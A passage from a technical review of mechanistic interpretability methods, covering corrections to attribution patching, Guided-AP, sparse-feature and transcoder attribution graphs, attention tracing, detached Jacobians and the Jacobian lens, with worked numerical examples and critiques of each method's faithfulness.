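Zhang and Wang call this head a duplicate-token head and suggest that its detection of repeated names interacts nonlinearly with the name swap. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists it as a previous-token head. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, previous-token heads pass information about a name to the token after it, where induction heads use it to detect the repetition. The effect must then pass through the attention of several more heads before it reaches the output, and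 those steps are a more likely source of the error. Zhang and Wang also swap the labels of two other heads, a name mover and a negative name mover. The mislabelling doesn't change their measurements, but it undermines their explanation.

Across all of GPT-2 Small's heads, the correction barely changed the rank correlation with the exact ranking (0.568 before, 0.567 after). It helped near the cut-off, where it raised the share of the true top 20 heads recovered from 95% to 100%.

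Zhang and Wang also scored edges with the five-step method and tested the resulting circuits on the MIB benchmark. These circuits beat those from EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the CPR was 1.76, above the 1.21 that Mueller and colleagues reported for exact edge patching. A more accurate estimate of the isolated effect should bring the result closer to exact patching, so better accuracy cannot easily explain why the CPR was higher than exact patching's.

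### The cost of treating heads separately

Attribution patching uses one gradient for all components, but integrated gradients can't do this when each head has its own path. Halfway along one head's path, that head's activation is halfway to its source value while the other heads respond as usual, so each head needs separate runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per path take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 days of GPU time for one task. EAP-IG moves the whole input together, so ten runs are enough for all components.

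Zhang and Wang argue that their correction can also share computation, because one second backward pass covers all the components. But a joint pass multiplies the Hessian by all the patch directions together, so each component's result also includes its interactions with the others. In the earlier example of a product of two components' outputs that both go from 1 to 0, the first-order estimate of −1 for each is exact, but the joint correction adds 0.5 to both and makes them wrong. Getting the curvature for one component alone takes a separate second backward pass.

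Runs are even harder to share across heads in the multi-step version, because each intermediate point requires a run in which only one head has changed. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for five steps, the same number as for ten-point integrated gradients, which they call infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the difference to each step reusing local curvature information, but their algorithm recomputes both derivatives at every step.

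For a single head, exact patching takes one forward pass, which is less compute than either method needs. A one-step correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, roughly five times as much. A second-order correction for individual components therefore saves compute only if the components can share passes without introducing too much interaction between them. Zhang and Wang needed the exact effects of all the heads anyway, to calculate the errors in their results.

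### Guided-AP

Zhang, Wang and colleagues start from exact patches instead. Their method, Guided-AP, uses the errors in the estimates for a small sample of components to correct the rest.

On a single prompt, Guided-AP looks for an error that many neurons share. One MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, and the budget is 256 exact patches. Guided-AP sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight random neurons from each. It then takes the median error of these 64 estimates and adds it to every estimate that it does not replace with an exact value. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates.

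The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five sampled neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.20. Correcting by the mean would make most of the other estimates worse.

Each patch used for the sample leaves one fewer for the top of the list. Sampling is worthwhile if the shared error is large enough to outweigh those lost patches and the sample's imprecision. On factual prompts, the best possible shift would have removed about 27% of the error that remained when all the computing time went to the top of the list. The 64-neuron sample achieved 97% of that benefit, and the lost patches reduced the benefit by less than half a percentage point. The net reduction in error was 26%, compared with 17% on indirect-object prompts and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% for Qwen3-14B and 14%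 to 18% for Qwen3-32B.

Part of the shared error depends on numerical precision. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with a more precise final step, the gain on Gemma's indirect-object prompts fell from 17% to 10%. When they also used the more precise values in the sample, the gain rose to 16%.

They also compared Guided-AP with derivative corrections. These are the results for indirect-object prompts on Gemma-2-9B, where the error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects:

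| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| HVP correction, 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step HVP correction, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients with four points, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 73.76 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches for all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.24 |

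The five-step correction took longer for 256 neurons than exact patching did for the whole layer. Integrated gradients matched the correction's accuracy in less than half the time, so researchers studying individual neurons seem to have little reason to choose the multi-step method. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches. Zhang and colleagues ran the HVPs one at a time and the patches in batches, so a better implementation might narrow the gap.

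The table also shows that attribution patching's total error was already below 1.5% on these neurons. Both Guided-AP and plain verification found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP therefore adds little to a search for a shortlist of important neurons, and is useful mainly for getting accurate values across a whole layer.

### Errors that recur across prompts

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove consistent errors, but Guided-AP can estimate them for each attention head from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts, choosing the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. They then added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts, without running any more exact patches. If a head's errors on three calibration prompts are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and its average estimate on the new prompts is 0.30,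 the corrected average is 0.42.

On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the exact patches covered only 13% and 18% of the heads. Using the same measurements directly as average effects gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them to correct the estimates. This suggests that the error in a head's estimate is more stable across prompts than the head's effect.

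The correction improves a head's estimate only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. On the indirect-object task, it raised the error of the averages by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B and did not help in Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, since the calibration measures a head mainly on prompts where its estimate is large. If a head's error averages 0.12 on those prompts but only 0.05 overall, a correction of 0.12 leaves an overall error of 0.07 in the other direction. Choosing calibration heads at random would avoid this bias but use many patches on heads with little effect.

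Calibration is also worthwhile only for longer analyses. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it recovers the time spent on calibration after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, spending that time on exact patches of the highest-scoring heads worked better in every setting. Using the learned errors to choose which heads to patch required even longer analyses to be worthwhile. At 1,000 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates did significantly better than this method in 108 of 120 comparisons and never did significantly worse.

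### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have replicated the HVP correction or Guided-AP, but other researchers have tested the first-order estimates that both methods start from. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared these estimates with exact patches of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost eight times larger than any that Zhang and Wang used. The estimates and patches agreed well on effect sizes and on which heads were most important, but less well on the full rankings, which fits the pattern in GPT-2 Small.

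The robot-control model π0.5 would be a harder test of the correction, because its first-order estimates did not correlate significantly with the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* measured effects with the squared error in the predicted action, which has curvature even when the model's response is linear. The quadratic term would capture that curvature. But first-order estimates were accurate for GR00T N1.7 with the same kind of metric, so at least part of the failure in π0.5 must come from the model or the size of the patches.

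## Attribution graphs from a linear replacement of the model

Attribution patching would be exact if everything after the patched component were linear. Some researchers therefore build a replacement for the model that is linear on a given prompt. Attributions within the replacement are exact, but the original model may not respond to interventions in the same way. The replacement's components are usually learned features, to which researchers had already applied ordinary attribution patching.

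### Attribution patching on learned features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for circuits of learned features in Pythia-70M. Their features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Since a change in fᵢ moves x along vᵢ, attribution patching estimates the isolated effect of the feature as

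(∇M · vᵢ) × (fᵢ in the source run − fᵢ in the base run)

The error ε made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues treated it as another component and scored it the same way, so that the parts still added up to the full activation. They found attribution patching accurate for features and errors, except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effects. Nanda had also found problems with the method in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten points.

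Fewer than 100 features and errors accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because one error node can carry an entire vector of unexplained activity. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit the team interpreted for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same observation.

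The features were still useful for interventions. In one experiment, the team trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then picked out the features that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the team ablated them. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

Connections between SAE features are harder to measure exactly. A feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, so a gradient can only approximate the strength of the connection.

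### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLPs themselves. Their team at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs from the residual stream. At layer ℓ, its features have activations

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual stream, W_enc^ℓ is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

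ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty on active features. The largest CLT for 18L, an 18-layer research model, has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a time, and an error of 21.7%.

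When the CLT replaced all of 18L's MLPs, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's in 50% of cases. The test excluded the easiest tokens, using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Its errors also compound, because each layer passes slightly wrong activations to the next.

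### Making one prompt linear

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, store its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and hold both fixed at these values in the replacement. At every layer and token position, they also add a constant, called an error node, equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's prediction.

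Every activation and logit now matches the original exactly, because adding y − ŷ to ŷ gives y however bad the prediction is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that the error nodes contain whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation because both are reliable only near one point.

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Between two features, everything is a fixed matrix, and the team defines the edge from feature s to feature t as

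A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s^ℓ is the vector that s adds at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector that t uses to compute its input. J^ℓ is the Jacobian from the point where s adds its vector at layer ℓ to the point where t reads its input, with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation divisors held constant. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before t.

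Suppose s has an activation of 3 and two attention heads connect it to t. One head has an attention weight of 0.5 and would pass on the signal with a strength of 0.8 at full attention. The other has a weight of 0.25 and a strength of 0.4. Then w is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the other edges into t add up to 0.7, the input to t is 2.2.

An edge measures how much s contributes to the input to t on this prompt, which is how much that input would fall if s were zero and every other feature stayed the same. Unlike attribution patching, this calculation has no source run.

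### Pruning the graph

The resulting attribution graph has nodes for token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If N is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

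N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose a logit gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from feature G, and F gets half of its input from G and half from an error node. G's influence on the logit is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the error node's is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because pruning uses absolute values, edges of +5 and −4.9 into the same node both count as important, even though they nearly cancel.

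The team also uses influence to measure how much of a graph is unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at token embeddings rather than error nodes. If G in the example gets all its input from embeddings, the score is 0.7. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for every important node whose immediate inputs are mostly features. On one prompt for 18L, the CLT graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. A graph from transcoders that each cover one layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

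### Adding 36 and 59

One published graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues manually grouped features with similar roles and found that separate pathways handle the last digit and the approximate size of the sum.

For the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed features that respond to that pair of endings, which feed features for sums ending in 5. Features for the rough size of each number feed features for a sum of about 92. Both pathways feed features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer "95".

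The intermediate features for pairs of endings are necessary because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" from the numbers in a single step. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If its input is positive for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be positive for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4.

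To test the graph, the team intervened on Haiku itself, setting the activations of one group of features at a time to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for a last digit weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. When the team suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, with the last digit of 6+6, but the model answered 91. The interventions therefore support the separation into two pathways better than they support an exact account of how each digit arises.

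The intervention method makes some of this agreement easy to get. Ameisen and colleagues compute the altered MLP outputs once for a range of layers, hold them fixed there, and let the model recompute only the layers after that range. They also keep the attention patterns fixed. A direct edge in the graph is a linear effect under those same conditions, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. Indirect effects are the real test. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, then for the graph to be right, suppressing A has to reduce C as well.

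The team also had some freedom in choosing the interventions. They usually picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the output. In a graph for the acronym "DAG", reversing the group for the letter A at its original strength had little effect on the answer, but reversing it at five times that strength had a larger effect.

### Agreement with the original model

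Ameisen and colleagues describe their case studies as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. They also checked the graphs more systematically by ablating each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature when they ablated the first. So the graphs are good at identifying which features affect which others. However, the correlation uses absolute effects, so it doesn't measure whether the graphs correctly show an effect as positive or negative.

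Predictions about whole perturbations were less accurate. The team applied the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, moderately in direction and severely in size. The team suspects that the missing normalisation divisors explain the errors in size. Attention was frozen in both models, so this comparison excludes any error from freezing it.

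Larger CLTs reconstructed the original activations better but seemed to agree slightly less with the original model under perturbation. A replacement that reconstructs activations better on ordinary text therefore may not compute them the same way the original model does.

Cross-layer features could cause part of this mismatch. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders give a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT collapses them into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to follow, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, and the original model may contain that loop. The training penalty encourages a CLT to replace a computation of several steps with a single step that has the same result. An active feature adds at most a fixed amount, λ, to the penalty, however many layers it writes to, while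 a chain of two features can add almost twice as much.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model, and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. Matching outputs tests only behaviour, and two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the paper's example, a graph shows a Texas feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". The relevant evidence about the original model is that it answers "Sacramento" when this feature is replaced with a California one.

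### Transcoders outside Anthropic

*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, so the method also works on models outside Anthropic. But both scores are computed from the graph alone, without intervening on the original model, so they can't show that the graph's mechanisms match the original model's.

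In each of 20 trials, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model's weights and then built attribution graphs without updating the CLT. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. On prompts about neighbouring facts, neither score changed much. Training the CLT further on general text from the edited model did not restore the replacement score.

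The researchers conclude that the error nodes absorbed what the old CLT could no longer model. A graph of the edited model would still reproduce every output exactly, and a reader who looked only at completeness would hardly notice that the CLT fit worse. The replacement score is therefore more informative than completeness, at least for detecting a CLT that no longer fits its model.

### What frozen attention leaves out

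An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moves, but not why the head attends where it does. In the earlier example, the edge from s to t was computed with an attention weight of 0.5. If doubling the activation of s raises this weight to 0.9, the contribution to t goes from 1.5 to 4.92. With the weight frozen at 0.5, the predicted contribution is 3.

The graphs do not explain why the model attends where it does, and sometimes that choice is the whole computation. Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" token. It does not show that the model attended to that token because it follows "Aunt". When Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the year in which World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B and leaves out the step that identifies 1945 as correct.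 Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing step. Since a head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, writing the residual stream on both sides as a sum of SAE features splits the score into one term for each pair of features:

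score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If a query-side feature has activation 2, a key-side feature has activation 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. With a hundred active features on each side there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers look at the largest terms.

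For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, these terms show heads attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the important heads' computation of where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

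The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others attend to it if the colour does not fit. Haiku does not seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side switched the attention between the two groups of heads and changed the answer from yes to no.

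Explaining attention this way loses some of the exactness of the earlier graphs. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of paths between them through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAE features at every layer, so at most one attention layer separates neighbouring features. But their edges pass through the original MLPs, so those attributions are local gradients again. The pairs also don't fully explain the attention weights, because the softmax normalises scores across positions, so a low score at another position may be why a head attends to a token.

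Other groups have tried to make attention easier to trace:

- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with sparsely active units. Together with transcoders, these gave a clear graph of how a two-layer model repeats earlier text, but the model was too small to show much else.
- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the features that determine a head's attention without training any SAEs.
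- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that each head attends to few tokens. Averaged over ten graphs, 90% of the attribution then needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. These graphs explain the retrained model, which may not do the task in the way the original GPT-2 did.

### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, makes a model linear on one prompt without training a replacement. The method runs the original model unchanged but treats certain quantities as constants when computing derivatives. These are the divisors in the normalisation steps, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. What remains is linear in the input embeddings, and because the models have no constant terms in their linear layers, the output y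 is exactly

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is the detached Jacobian for that token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and columns. Unlike a Jacobian averaged over many prompts, they have to be recomputed for every input.

Golden compared this sum with the true output in two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers, close to the rounding error at each precision. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings did not reproduce the output.

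The matrices can be approximated well with a few directions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the leading ones correspond to words such as "bridge" and "most", which is the word the model actually predicted. In a pilot experiment, Golden added the matrix from "The Golden Gate" to the middle of a model as it continued another prompt. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt about Arizona, produced text about a Grand Canyon trail named after the bridge. These examples show that the matrix contains usable information about the phrase, but they don't test whether the matrix predicts how the model responds to a change in its input.

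### Reconstruction against prediction

The Swish function, x · σ(x), is one of the activation functions that Golden linearises, and it shows why an exact reconstruction can be a poor prediction. At x = 2 the sigmoid σ(x) is 0.881, so Swish is 1.762. Holding the sigmoid at this value turns the function into a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.881. The true derivative is larger because the sigmoid rises with x too:

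σ(x) + x · σ(x) · (1 − σ(x)) = 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091

The frozen line and the tangent both match the function at x = 2, but they give different predictions elsewhere:

| x | Swish | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 | 2.85 |

Moving from 2 to 3 raises Swish by 1.10. The tangent predicts a rise of 1.09, and the frozen map predicts 0.88. With smaller steps, the tangent's relative error shrinks towards zero, but the frozen map's does not, because its slope is 19% too low at x = 2. Like the similar rule in RelP, the frozen map does better when an intervention removes the input. The perfect fit at x = 2 does not determine which slope to use.

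The problem is more serious when two signals multiply each other. Llama's MLPs compute Swish(u) · v, where u and v are both linear in the input, and Golden holds the whole factor Swish(u) constant. With u = 2 and v = 3, the output is 5.28, which the frozen map, 1.76 · v, reproduces exactly. If an intervention raises u to 3 and leaves v unchanged, the true output rises to 8.57, but the frozen map predicts no change. Holding v and the sigmoid in Swish(u) constant instead gives the map 2.64 · u, which also reproduces 5.28 exactly but attributes the whole output to u.

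Many other matrices would also reproduce the output. For a single input vector x, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y, but it contains no information about the model beyond this one input and output. The detached Jacobian is a more plausible description of the computation because it comes from the model's own weights and attention patterns. However, its plausibility depends on which quantities were frozen, and the small reconstruction error doesn't justify that choice.

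Golden acknowledges that the match holds only at the exact input, and that the matrices can be very different a short distance away. Golden argues that there is little need to explore the space between real inputs, because they are tokens, which occupy isolated points. That is reasonable for describing a single forward pass. But activation patching changes internal activations, and even swapping one token for another moves the model to a point where the old matrices no longer apply.

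## The Jacobian lens and averaged derivatives

A Jacobian computed for a single prompt, such as Golden's detached Jacobian, may not apply to other prompts. Researchers average Jacobians over many prompts to find directions in the residual stream that have the same effect across them. The average depends less on any one prompt, but effects that change sign between prompts cancel out.

### Linear relation estimates

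Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians to study how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is playing an instrument and the answer is "trumpet". Let s be the residual stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let o = F(s) be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. F contains many nonlinear steps. For each relation, the team replaced it with one linear map plus a constant:

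LRE(s) = βWs + b, with W = mean of ∂F/∂s and b = mean of [F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s]

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. Each mean is over eight example subjects. With one example and β = 1, the formula is the ordinary tangent approximation.

The averaging assumes that F is linear apart from errors whose values and slopes cancel across subjects. These errors did not fully cancel in the language model GPT-J, where the true change in o between two subjects was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times the change predicted by W for four relations. The factor β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this.

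Flat regions, such as those of saturated attention, could cause such an underestimate. Averaging over more examples does not help if they all lie in flat regions.

The team tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as GPT-J for most subjects. It also did better than a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. But no linear method matched GPT-J on more than 6% of company CEOs, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly, so it must retrieve those names in a less linear way.

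To test the map causally, Hernandez and colleagues ran it backwards. If o′ is the final-layer vector for a subject who plays the guitar, the edit to Miles Davis is

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

where W† is an approximate inverse that uses only the strongest directions of W. Adding Δs to s should make the model answer "guitar". Averaged over relations, such edits succeeded 81% of the time, about as often as inserting the other subject's own representation. The figure is somewhat optimistic because the team chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximise this score.

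The linear map predicted the model's answer only 59% of the time on average. An edit can therefore work even where the map describes the model poorly, because the edit only has to push s far enough towards the new answer.

The maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. The team gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and asked it to complete the statement a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer on 2% of these prompts, while the map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it on 54%.

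### From one relation to the whole vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, extended the approach from one relation to everything a model might say. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, works as follows for a layer ℓ:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the final-layer residual stream with respect to h, both at position t and at every later position t′.
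3. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer, J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix.

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that, averaged over contexts, the activation tends to make the model produce that token now or later. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

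Each token also has a direction at each layer called its J-lens vector, v, which is the matching row of W_U J_ℓ. Ignoring the final normalisation, adding δ to an activation increases the token's score by v · δ on average, to first order. For a step of fixed length, this increase is largest when δ points along v. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes v as the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts. The steepest direction in any single context can be different.

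### Comparison with direct readouts

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate activations, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. This is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the representation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree in the last several layers, and that the J-lens also gives readable results in some earlier layers where the logit lens does not. In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens output is mostly noise too. They still consider the logit lens useful, and it recovers much of the same structure.

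Most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from including later positions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, explains why with the example of Michael Jordan. A model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reaches "Jordan", but is unlikely to output it as the next word, so a lens that considers only the next token is unlikely to find it. Versions of the J-lens without later positions did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's quantitative tests, although Gurnee and colleagues found them more readable in earlier layers.

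The tuned lens trains a linear map to predict the model's output from each layer. This map learns whatever correlates with the output, so on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, it tends to show the answer instead of that step. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change in a layer's activations, so it is less likely to include the results of later computation.

### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors can add up to any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. An algorithm finds a point in this set close to a given activation. That point is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

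The J-space component accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of conscious access in the brain, but take no position on subjective experience.

### Swaps and injections

To test whether a model uses these directions, the researchers swapped an activation's coordinates along two concept vectors. If the activation has a coordinate of 4 along the "spider" vector and 0.5 along the "ant" vector, the swap makes them 0.5 and 4, and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. Swapping at every position of the spider prompt changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the models ranked the answer matching the new concept first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

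The "spider" vector might contain some of the "8" vector, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. The team therefore compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

The same vector can also serve several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap strength raised this to 101. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was weak in the lens, especially for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that differ from their J-lens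 vectors.

In another experiment, the team told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the user's message. In most trials the model named the injected concept when the time came to report it. It did not say the word earlier in its response, so the vector's effect depended on the question.

### Controls outside the J-space

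Other directions that encode the same concept might work equally well, so these results do not show that the J-space is special. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it and subtracting an average over other concepts. They split this vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, and the second used the two-step prompts.

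| Swap | Named item (new item in top five) | Two-step prompts (new answer first) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6% to 7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first experiment and about 10% to 15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. In the first experiment, this is partly true by construction, because J-lens vectors are the directions that raise a word's score most on average. The two-step result is stronger evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate word.

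The last row suggests that the remainder works largely by changing the J-space in later layers. But the researchers held the coordinates at their original values, which kept the original concept in place throughout the model. Some of the drop from 28% to 6% could come from that concept still making the old answer more likely.

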